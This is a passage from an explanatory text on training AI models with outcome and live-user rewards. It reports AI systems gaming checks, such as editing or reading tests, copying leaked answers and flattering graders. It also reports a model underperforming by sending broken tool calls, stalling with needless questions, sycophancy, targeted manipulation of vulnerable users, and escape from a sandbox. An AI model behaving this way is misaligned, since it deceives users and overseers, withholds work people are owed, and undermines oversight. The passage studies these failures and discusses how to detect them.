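These numbers mean little if answers leak into the data. A search tool may put the wrong date on an article, so Turtel's team had another model look for news that revealed later events, and removed the affected test questions. They also made sure every test forecast came after the last training outcome. A subtler leak comes from collecting only settled questions. If a team gathers questions in March and finds "Will the minister resign before June?" already settled, the answer is almost certainly yes. Turtel's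 team therefore kept only test questions whose original closing date had passed. During training, they showed the model each question once, in chronological order, because it could memorize the outcomes on a second pass.

The wording of a generated question can reveal its answer. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) has a language model compare each part of a question with the answer and rewrite anything that reveals it.

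Later work has found similar benefits. *Future-as-Label* (2026) reports that a model trained on real outcomes made better forecasts than a much larger model of the same generation, though it warns that automated systems for deciding what happened may introduce biases. *FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided leaks by asking about events that had not happened yet. Each evening the system posed 500 questions about the next day, stored forecasts from a small model that could search the web, and filled in the rewards a day later. Over eight days of training, three models generally improved in accuracy, Brier score and calibration. But the models could look up prediction-market odds, so they may partly have learned to find other people's forecasts.

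Real outcomes are still noisy evidence about the quality of a forecast. An event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten, and a correct forecast of 70% then scores worse than a forecast of 50%. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, warn that rewarding a single outcome can also teach a model to write reasoning that rationalizes the result. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) puts the gain from outcome training at 5–10% of the Brier score. It treats drift towards 0% or 100% as a sign that the model has stopped searching and reasoning properly, and suggests stopping training early to prevent this.

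### When an early measure can stand in for a late one

Few outcomes appear by the next day, so a team that wants its bug fixes to last a year may prefer to train on something it can measure in the first week. For this kind of problem, Athey and co-authors proposed a *surrogate index*, which predicts the late outcome from several early measures. The team fits it on old cases where the early measures and the late outcome are both known, then applies it to new cases where only the early measures exist. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, describes a cruder version that multiplies the short-run change in a metric by a conversion factor.

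*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind the method:

- In the new experiment, cases that get different treatments are otherwise comparable, as they are under random assignment.
- Once we know the early measures and the background facts, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the late outcome. This is *surrogacy*, and it requires the treatment to affect the late outcome only through the early measures.
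- The early measures predict the late outcome in the same way in the old and new cases.

Surrogacy can also fail when a hidden factor affects both the short-term and long-term outcomes. Customers with skilled engineers may report fewer errors in the first week and also have fixes that last longer, which makes a week with few errors look more valuable than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes an extreme case, the surrogate paradox, in which a change raises short-term engagement but lowers long-term retention.

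Surrogate indices have worked in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that after the first month, index-based estimates of an intervention's effect were indistinguishable from estimates based on actual revenue over 18 months. A targeting policy based on the index detectably beat the status quo, while one optimized directly on revenue from the first one to six months did not. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), a study at Netflix, concluded that short tests are probably worth the loss of reliability because they let a company run more experiments. But training a policy against a measure puts much more optimization pressure on it than choosing among changes that people designed.

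An invented example shows what training can do. In a team's old records, thorough fixes produce one error report in their first week and 80% of them last a year. Botched fixes produce five reports and 40% last. The team fits a line through these points:

predicted chance of lasting = 0.9 − 0.1 × error reports in the first week

Of the fixes the starting policy writes, 59% are thorough, 40% are botched, and 1% are of a kind that doesn't appear in the records. This last kind hides the error message and leaves the bug in place. These fixes produce no reports, so the index gives them 0.9, but only 10% of them last. If the team trains on the index, the closed-form optimum gives the following results.

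| KL penalty | Fixes that hide the error | Predicted to last | Actually last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1% | 64% | 63% |
| β = 0.1 | 4% | 80% | 76% |
| β = 0.02 | 72% | 87% | 30% |

Moderate training helps, because it mostly replaces botched fixes with thorough ones. With a weaker penalty, the policy produces many fixes that hide errors, which affects the late outcome in ways the early measure doesn't record. Surrogacy held in the old records only because nobody had been hiding errors. A team that trains on an index should therefore keep measuring the late outcome for a random sample of the current policy's outputs, and refit the index or stop training if it stops predicting that outcome.

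### How long to wait

Waiting longer captures more consequences but makes the evidence older. If the team updates the policy every day and waits 30 days for outcomes, each outcome describes a policy 30 updates old. The reweighting described earlier can only partly correct for this delay.

Liang and colleagues prove a bound that can help in choosing how many weeks of consequences to count. If each week counts γ times as much as the week before, and weekly rewards have fixed limits, then ignoring everything after week N changes the estimated difference between two policies by at most γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. With γ = 0.9, this error is at most 31% of the largest possible difference after 10 weeks and 4% after 30 weeks. The bound is only as good as the choice of γ, because a γ that is too low can make a serious harm in the second year look negligible.

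Past records can show how long most of the relevant outcomes take to appear. If 85% of the bugs that customers reopen are reopened within 30 days, a 30-day measure is probably a reasonable training signal, and the team can keep the one-year results for audits. Instead of waiting for harm that can't be undone, the team needs to use a simulation or the restrictions on the policy's actions described earlier.

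### Crediting one output among many causes

A customer may renew a contract because the bug fixes were good, because the price fell, or because switching was too much trouble. The cleanest way to separate these causes is to assign cases at random to the old and new policies and compare the average outcomes. But this takes a lot of data when the output has only a small effect on the outcome. If 80% of customers renew and the better policy raises this by 1 percentage point, the team needs about 12,800 customers in each group for the difference to equal two standard errors. If the same policy cuts the share of reopened bugs from 18% to 15%, about 1,200 fixes in each group are enough. This is a reason to train on the outcome closest to the output that still reflects the goal.

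Forecasts are unusually easy to compare because a forecast rarely changes the event. Han's team had the model make four forecasts for each question and scored all four against the same event, so luck affected all of them together. But a customer can install only one of four proposed bug fixes, so the developers training the model see the consequences of that one and have to simulate or predict the rest. They can still subtract from the observed result a prediction made before the fix. If bugs in one project come back 40% of the time, a fix that lasts there deserves more credit than one that lasts in a project where bugs almost never come back.

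In a long task, it is also hard to tell from a single late result which step caused it. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) discusses rubrics that grade the research behind a forecast, which give feedback sooner and aren't skewed by lucky guesses. But they again rely on a judge who may be wrong about which steps help, so developers still need outcomes to check the rubric.

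### Outcomes that never arrive

On average, 35.65% of the questions in *FutureWorld* had no retrievable answer at the scheduled time. Some websites published late, and some events were postponed or canceled. Han and colleagues discarded these questions, and acknowledge that this wastes data because some answers would have appeared later.

Discarding events whose outcomes are missing can bias the training. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 events happen, and that news sites report 90% of these on time but confirm only 50% of the 600 events that don't happen. The team then has 360 yes answers, 300 no answers and 340 missing answers. If it discards the missing ones, the policy learns from data in which 55% of the events happen, although the true figure is 40%. If the team counts every missing answer first as a no and then as a yes, it can only place the true share between 36% and 70%. Following up a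 random sample of the missing cases narrows this range considerably. If 6 of 50 turn out to be yes, the estimate for all 1,000 events is about 40%.

Missing outcomes are a worse problem when the policy affects which ones go missing. A customer who gives up on the software after a bad fix won't reopen the bug, so if the team counts every bug that isn't reopened as fixed, it will record the bad fix as a success. Training can then reward the policy for fixes that drive customers away. The team should therefore record departures as a separate outcome and contact a sample of the customers who left.

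## Training on the behaviour of live users

Many of the outcomes in the previous section take months to arrive. A company with many users can get feedback much faster by recording what people do after they see an output, such as whether they keep a piece of code, complain about it, click on an ad or press a thumbs-up button. This feedback is easy to collect, but the policy can influence it directly, so training can make the feedback more positive without improving the product.

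### A new coding model every five hours

Cursor sells a code editor with built-in AI, including its own coding model, Composer. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains Composer on its users' reactions. They say this helps because simulated coding environments reproduce the user's computer well but not the user. A Cursor researcher adds in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model can sometimes tell that an environment is fake, and then tries tricks that earn reward there.

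One training cycle has five steps:

1. People work with the current version of Composer, and the editor records their reactions.
2. Cursor's software turns these interactions, which amount to billions of tokens (short pieces of text), into rewards.
3. The training program updates the model's weights.
4. The new version runs through a set of benchmarks, including Cursor's own CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
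5. If it passes, Cursor releases it and starts collecting reactions to it.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly so. Even then, the rewards are noisy and each update needs a large batch. Jackson and colleagues expect that older data would make training harder and over-optimization more likely. Composer can learn this quickly because users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit. Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents work alone for longer, since users would judge a finished task.

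Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product. Edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. Cursor reported these figures itself, without sample sizes or margins of error, and didn't say whether the first two are relative changes or percentage points.

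Even a precise figure for the share of edits users keep could be misleading. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 of 100 requests are easy and users keep 90% of the edits for them, while the other 20 are hard and users keep 40%. If the model attempts everything, users keep 80 of 100 edits. If it stops attempting the hard requests, they keep 72 of 80. The share of edits kept rises from 80% to 90%, but users get eight fewer useful edits. Composer did learn to avoid difficult work, in two ways.

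### Why discarding samples is not neutral

Composer reads files and runs commands by sending *tool calls*, which are requests in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded any training sample that contained an invalid call, which looks like a technical fault and provides little evidence about the code. Composer learned to send an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Because Cursor then discarded the sample, the failure never earned a negative reward.

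Discarding has this effect because methods such as GRPO change the policy in proportion to each sample's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward. A discarded sample changes nothing, so discarding it is equivalent to giving it a reward equal to the baseline. On a task where honest attempts usually score below the baseline, this is a higher reward than an honest attempt usually gets.

Suppose that success earns 1 and failure earns −1. Two thirds of tasks are easy, with a 95% chance of success, and one third are hard, with a 20% chance. Honest attempts then succeed 70% of the time, so their average reward is 0.4, which we use as the baseline for every task. A broken call in effect earns this baseline of 0.4, which is better than the average for an honest attempt at a hard task (−0.6) but worse than the average for an honest attempt at an easy one (0.9).

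If 1% of the starting policy's attempts contain a broken call, the closed-form optimum with β = 0.2 raises this share to 60% on hard tasks and reduces it to nearly zero on easy ones. The penalties for honest failures are concentrated on hard tasks, and the probability they remove shifts to other actions. The success rate among the recorded samples rises from 70% to 82%, while the share of all tasks completed falls from about 69% to 66%. If the baseline follows the recorded average, it also rises, which further favours broken calls.

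Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented example, giving broken calls a reward of −1 reduces them to about 0.1% of attempts on hard tasks. A separate baseline for each task would also help, as long as it accurately predicted how well honest attempts do. As with the missing outcomes in the previous section, discarding samples is most harmful when the policy can affect which ones are discarded.

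A penalty on the whole task can fail to correct accidental errors, because one invalid tool call among hundreds barely affects the final reward. When training a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the wrong call less probable, and Cursor trains the model to produce the same probabilities at that step without the hint.

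The second failure involved samples that Cursor kept. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could not be penalised for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking always remained the better choice. Without a correction, the share of responses containing edits would have dropped steeply.

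A simple version of such a reward gives 1 for an edit the user keeps, −1 for one the user rejects and 0 for a question. If a request is clear but difficult, and the model has a 40% chance of making a good edit, the expected reward for attempting it is −0.2. Asking a question gives 0, so it scores higher no matter how many questions the user has already answered. One remedy is to score the request instead of the edit, so that the model also gets −1 if it ends without making a requested edit. Attempting the edit is then better than giving up, and a question raises the expected reward only if the answer improves the chance of a good edit. Cursor says it changed its reward function to stabilize the behavior but doesn't say how.

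### Do real users make reward hacking harder?

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on a live product gives the policy more to exploit, because every stage from data collection to the reward calculation can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are also more likely to be detected. A policy that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas users trying to finish their work notice that something is wrong, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

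That last statement is true but doesn't help, because reward hacking arises when the reward fails to capture what users want. Cursor's own two cases only weakly support the rest of the argument. Cursor found the needless questions by monitoring how often Composer edited code, and it doesn't say that user complaints exposed either failure. Users had presumably noticed the extra questions, but their annoyance did not outweigh what the model gained by avoiding bad edits.

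Cheating in a simulation can also be detected. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor and warned that this led to more reward hacking. Cursor used monitoring agents to find and diagnose the problems. In both settings, detecting the cheating required looking at behavior that the reward didn't measure.

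Real users provide a useful check on faults that get in their way. A programmer will quickly reject code that won't run, and training can use that reaction directly instead of relying on a simulated user to predict it. But a programmer may keep code with a security flaw for years. Some faults please users, and training on live feedback makes those faults worse.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

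In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. A thumbs-down is often informative, because it usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favor agreeable answers, so the new reward probably added to the sycophancy.

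The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. Such changes can still favour flattery when combined. Suppose a flattering answer earns 0.25 less reward than a candid one, and each of three changes adds 0.1 to the flattering answer's reward. After any one change the candid answer still scores 0.15 higher, but after all three the flattering answer scores 0.05 higher. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs ratings.

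OpenAI had several checks in place before the release:

| Check | Result | Why it did not stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests of ability and behavior | Generally good | They were not broad or deep enough to catch sycophancy |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model | It relied on ratings, preferences and usage, which can all reward flattery |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the model felt slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and the favorable numbers outweighed the doubts |
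| A dedicated test for sycophancy | None existed | Research on related problems had not become part of the release process |

The A/B test was the weakest of these checks for flattery, because thumbs ratings were now both part of the reward and one of the test's main measures. If users approve of flattery, it raises both the reward and the test score. Only the expert testers disagreed, and OpenAI released the model anyway because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

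OpenAI completed the release on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Afterwards, OpenAI began adding a sycophancy test to its release process. It also committed to blocking a release over behavior problems even when the A/B results look good, giving more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases trying a model first with volunteers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people come to regret bad advice, as in the hindsight ratings of the previous section, but less when they stay pleased with a chatbot that keeps agreeing with them.

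### Learning which users to manipulate

An average sample of conversations will show flattery that works on most people, but it may miss harmful behavior aimed at a small minority. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training can produce this targeted behavior too. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained language model, on feedback from simulated users in four settings. The users talked about personal problems as if to a therapist, tried to book tickets, asked whether to try something risky, or asked political questions.

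Another language model played the users and rated the replies from 1 to 10. Each round of training used the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples. When every simulated user would reward bad behavior, the policy began giving harmful replies within a few rounds. In the booking task, the tool failed but the user couldn't see the error, and the policy learned to say the booking had succeeded.

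Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users "gameable", meaning they would reward a chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The others rated such replies badly. The policy could read a short profile of each user, and the profiles of gameable users suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when 2% of users were gameable, the policy learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to give the others appropriate advice.

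The policy learned to target gameable users even when their profiles didn't mention gullibility. In one test, the only difference was that gameable users liked red and the rest liked blue, and the policy learned to use the color. In another, both groups started with identical messages and the policy could tell them apart only through conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others. Both tests used an even mix of the two groups, so they don't show how well this targeting would work if only 2% of users were gameable.

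This kind of harm is hard to see in averages. If a policy gives harmful advice in 90% of its conversations with 2% of users and never to anyone else, only 1.8% of all conversations are harmful. General benchmarks may miss the harm entirely, because their prompts don't contain the cues that trigger it. In the experiment where 2% of users were gameable, the trained policy scored no differently from the original model on two sycophancy tests and a toxicity test.

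The team also tried two remedies. The first, mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data, improved the benchmark scores but had little effect on harmful behavior in the therapy task, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data.

The second remedy was to have another language model screen the conversations and veto harmful ones. Williams and colleagues tested discarding the vetoed conversations and, separately, using them as negative examples, as Cursor did with broken tool calls. Screening often reduced the harm, but neither treatment was clearly better. In the booking task, screening stopped the policy from lying about the booking. The policy then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather, which the screening model often missed.

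Reading the policy's written reasoning was not a reliable check either. It nearly always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

The experiment involved no real users, and parts of it were artificial, such as a booking tool that always failed. The main policy was small even for 2024, although harmful behavior also increased in models of up to 27 billion parameters. The results show that ordinary feedback training can produce targeted manipulation, but they do not measure how common it is in commercial products. The finding about profiles matters for any chatbot that remembers its users. OpenAI reports that memory worsened the effects of sycophancy in some cases, though it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

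### Training on clicks, purchases and votes

Advertising is a favorable case for live feedback because companies already measure the result and can run large randomized tests. Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model at Meta to rewrite advertisers' text to get more clicks. They collected past ads that an advertiser had run in several versions, with different text but the same image, title and target audience. They paired these versions and treated the text with the higher click rate as the preferred one. They then trained a reward model on the pairs and optimized the policy against it with KL and length penalties.

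Learning from pairs worked better than predicting each ad's click rate, because the predicted rates were worse at ranking similar texts. Keeping the image and audience fixed also stops the reward model from scoring a text higher because it appeared with an attractive photograph.

From February to April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 advertisers in the United States to either the new model or one trained only to imitate good ads. The new model raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3% of views. The reported standard error gives a 95% confidence interval for the increase of just under 1% to about 13%, so the gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

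Advertisers with the new model also created 18.5% more text variations, while the number of ads stayed about the same. Meta's delivery system favors the versions that perform best, so part of the gain may come from having more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that clicks stand in for purchases, which are closer to the advertiser's goal but too rare to train on easily. If one click in fifty leads to a purchase, measuring the purchase rate as precisely as the click rate takes about fifty times as many views. A misleading ad can get clicks from people who leave once they see the product, and the experiment didn't measure purchases or whether customers were satisfied with what they bought.

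Two features of the project limited the opportunity for such hacking. The model learned from past ads in a single round, so it could not keep adjusting to clicks on its own text. An advertiser also had to select each text before Facebook showed it.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) looked directly for deception. They trained two language models, each with about 8 billion parameters, to write sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For each case, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated readers chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message that most readers preferred. In the version reported below, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. The prompts included an instruction to stay truthful.

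El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new cases per task. Another language model compared each message with its source and flagged problems. The first row for each task gives the trained model's win rate against its original version, where 50% is a tie. The other rows give the share of messages flagged before and after training.

| Measure | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: win rate | 50.5% | 55.9% |
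| Sales: misrepresentation | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: win rate | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| Social media: win rate | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behavior | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Most of the problems became more common, but the paper's summary makes the pattern look stronger than it is. For example, it reports 188.6% more disinformation alongside a 7.5% gain in engagement. Those figures are for Qwen on the social media task, where flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 of 1,024. Disinformation from the Llama model fell by 29% on the same task. For sales and elections, the summary combines gains and harms from different models or training methods. The 40% relative increase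 in misrepresentation for Qwen in sales amounts to about four more pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated readers described by demographic facts instead of biographies. Populist rhetoric again increased for both models and both training methods. On average, misrepresentation also rose and disinformation in elections didn't change, while encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that training for approval changes political rhetoric, but its effect on false claims depends on the model, the task and the audience.

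In a test, real people preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This supports the claim that persuasion learned on simulated customers carries over to people. The test didn't show whether people would punish false claims after a purchase, since nobody received a product. One of the trained model's pitches described a phone-style protective case for a watch as silicone, although the original product description didn't mention the material. A buyer might discover such an error and return the product, but the experiment's reward didn't account for anything that happened after the choice.

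### Comparison groups, separate measures and rollback

A team that trains on live feedback should keep a random group of users on an old, fixed version, because comparing each new version only with the one before it misses slow damage. A five-hour cycle produces about 34 versions a week. Suppose that 20% of sessions end with a complaint and each update raises that rate by 0.1 percentage points. Detecting one such increase at two standard errors would take about 1.3 million sessions in each group. After a week the rate would have risen by 3.4 points, and a comparison with the fixed version could detect that with about 1,200 sessions in each group.

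The team should assign each user to a single group, because a person's experience with one answer affects how they react to the next. If colleagues share code, it makes sense to put the whole organization in one group, since one person's accepted edit can cause trouble for another.

The comparison should include measures that are not in the reward, such as the reopened bugs and expert reviews kept out of training in the bug-fixing example. The team should also track simple counts over all requests, such as how many requests end in an edit, how many questions the assistant asks and how many samples the training program discards. Both of Composer's failures would have been visible in these counts, whatever happened to the average reward. For advertising text, refunds and complaints are better checks than another count of clicks.

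A random audit of 400 conversations contains only about eight people from a group that makes up 2% of users, so the team should collect a separate sample of conversations with vulnerable users, such as people discussing addiction or a mental health crisis. It can also send the policy the same message with different user profiles and check whether the advice gets worse for some of them. Since the policy may use a cue that nobody thought to test, experts should also read a sample of the best-rated conversations, where successful manipulation is most likely to appear.

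The stopping rules described earlier still apply, but fast updates make rollback harder. OpenAI needed about two days to recognize its problem and another day to reverse it. A team releasing a version every five hours would have replaced the model about 14 times in those three days. Such a team has to keep older versions ready to run, along with a record of the data and reward that produced each one. Before training resumes, it has to correct the reward and rescore the feedback that users gave to the faulty versions, since their approval may have contributed to the problem.

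## How policies exploit tests and graders, and what reduces it

Real users usually complain when software doesn't work, but an automatic test passes anything that meets its conditions. A policy trained on test results can therefore learn to meet those conditions without doing the task.

Many tests can be exploited. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes how auditors asked three leading models to cheat on 1,860 tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. Without seeing the grading code, the models found exploits in 409 tasks (22%). In Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used benchmark, 47 of the 89 tasks had at least one exploit. These figures don't show how often a policy would exploit such tasks without being asked to.

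### Four kinds of exploit

| Kind | What the policy does | What appears in the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfying the test but not the task | Writes code that recognizes the test's inputs, or submits files with the right format and invented contents | Pass rates rise on visible tests but not on held-out ones |
| Altering the test or its report | Edits a test, changes how the program measures time, or crashes the grader | Writes to test or configuration files; the reported score differs from one recomputed elsewhere |
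| Finding the answer instead of working it out | Reads a leaked solution or looks up a published one | Reads of files the task doesn't mention; a correct answer after very few steps |
| Persuading a judging model | Adds confident justifications, disclaimers or messages to the grader | The judge's scores rise while tests and experts find no improvement |

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions and told models to follow the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of one set of these tasks and 76% of another. In one case it wrote an object that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed.

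Copied answers are harder to notice because they are often correct. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, asked agents to find certain records in a large log file, a task that takes about eight steps. OpenAI's o3 found a file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps. The grader marked the result correct, and only the record of file reads revealed the shortcut. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reports that Cursor found something similar when it had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro. The reviewing model judged that 63% of the successful attempts had retrieved a known solution.

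Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview tried to please a judge during training in February 2026. The model wrote notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to raise a reward meant to encourage honesty.

A policy can learn to exploit loopholes without being told to look for them. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* trained models with reinforcement learning in four games with different loopholes, and the models often learned to use them. In Thaman's tests, DeepSeek-R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model but learned mainly from examples. Their later training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

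Reading a model's written reasoning catches many exploits but not all. In Thaman's tests, 72% of exploits came with an explicit rationale, which usually presented the shortcut as an efficient way to work. A monitor that reads only the reasoning could miss the other 28%.

Rules that search the logs can also miss exploits. Thaman checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits, but a sample of 50 can't exclude a miss rate of about 6%. That is nearly as high as the 6.5% exploit rate that the rules measured in the ordinary environments.

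### Planting exploits that a program can detect

Researchers can plant an exploit and record whether the agent uses it, instead of judging its behavior afterwards. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) introduced this method using text-based games. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) applied it to the 89 tasks of Terminal Bench 2.1, a revised version of the benchmark with fewer accidental loopholes.

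Researchers added a folder called `admin` to each task, containing the reference solution and the tests. A program recorded any access to these files, so nobody had to interpret the agent's intentions. Five agents attempted each task once under each of five conditions, for 2,225 runs in total. One condition left the prompt unchanged. The other four each added one item to it: a general warning to avoid unintended solutions, a warning about a possible information leak, a ban on opening solution or test files, or a ban on reading the `admin` folder.

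The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No instruction | General warning | Leak warning | Solutions and tests banned | Folder banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
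| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic condition for unforeseen exploits, because developers can't name a loophole they don't know about. Across the four models other than Gemini, it cut the rate from 33% to 18%, while banning solution and test files cut it to about 1%. Instructions therefore work well against known exploits but only about halve the use of unknown ones. Gemini's rate rose after the general warning by about 1.6 standard errors, which could be chance, but the warning clearly didn't solve the problem.

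Even a specific ban can leave a loophole. When the prompt told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder, the model ran the solution script and reasoned that the ban covered only reading. Zhong and colleagues also found that strict instructions help less on complex work. Their strictest prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on single-file exercises, but a similar change cut it only from 66% to 54% on larger software projects.

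The figures from Roth and colleagues may overstate or understate cheating. The watcher detects when an agent opens a file, but can't detect whether it uses the contents. The note in the folder, as printed in the paper, describes the files but doesn't forbid reading them, so some access in the first condition may have been innocent. In one such run, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the tests and offered to redo the work without them. The watcher also can't detect exploits that don't touch the folder, so total cheating may be higher than reported.

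A model's behavior on one benchmark is also a poor guide to its behavior on another. Roth's team tested the four models other than Gemini on ImpossibleBench and EvilGenie. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks in ImpossibleBench, but none cheated more than 2% of the time on EvilGenie. Of these four, GLM-5.2 cheated most on the planted files and least on ImpossibleBench.

The effect of task difficulty depends on how much effort the exploit takes. Agents opened the planted files more often on harder tasks, and all 13 models in Thaman's study used more exploits when the honest solution became longer but the shortcuts stayed the same. But Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on easier tasks. A likely reason is that opening a leaked solution takes the same effort on any task, while getting around a contradictory test requires understanding the code. A team that measures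 exploits only on easy tasks may therefore underestimate how often they will occur on hard ones.

### What learning to exploit does elsewhere

A policy that learns to cheat on tests may also behave badly in other situations. Two Anthropic studies reached different conclusions about how far the bad behavior spreads.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues describe a model that learned to hack coding environments during reinforcement learning. According to Rogero, learning to hack drastically increased the model's deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. RLHF removed the misconduct from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

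In August 2026, Qi and colleagues trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments. Models had hacked some of them in earlier training, and quality reviewers had found the rest hackable. Anthropic reports that the trained model broke out of a simulated sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked simulated outside systems. It would also tamper with its own reward and give advice on making bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

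Qi's team found that the model misbehaved mostly in situations that looked graded. It refused harmful requests from ordinary users about as reliably as before, but the harmful behavior returned when the prompt said the model would be graded and the grader was visible.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the earlier study, the model's misconduct after RLHF also depended on the setting. A complex task with tools resembles a training environment more than a chat does, so the earlier model may also have been responding to signs of grading. Qi's team tested the effect of such signs directly by varying whether a situation looked graded, which made it easier to see which situations led to misconduct.

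Other training probably matters too. In the earlier study, RLHF removed only part of the misconduct. Anthropic says its 2026 work found that training environments designed for alignment can substantially reduce hacking. The studies also differ in their models and environments, so we can't tell from comparing them how much each difference contributes.

A policy may learn a general habit of doing whatever the grader rewards, which would explain why its misconduct depends on signs that it is being graded. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this habit in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by giving OpenAI's o3 different beliefs about what people want and what graders reward. According to Rogero, o3 strongly favored the grader when the two conflicted, and increasingly so as training progressed.

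Misconduct that appears only under grading is still a serious problem in a coding agent, because much of its ordinary work ends with tests or a review. It is also harder to detect with chat-based safety tests. Anthropic says it saw no sign in its pre-release audits of the severe misconduct that later occurred in cybersecurity evaluations. The company has since added a test with no legitimate solution to see how its models respond.

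### Removing impossible and broken tasks

When a task has no honest solution, only a cheat can earn the reward. GRPO learns nothing from the task while every attempt fails, but it strongly reinforces the first cheat that succeeds.

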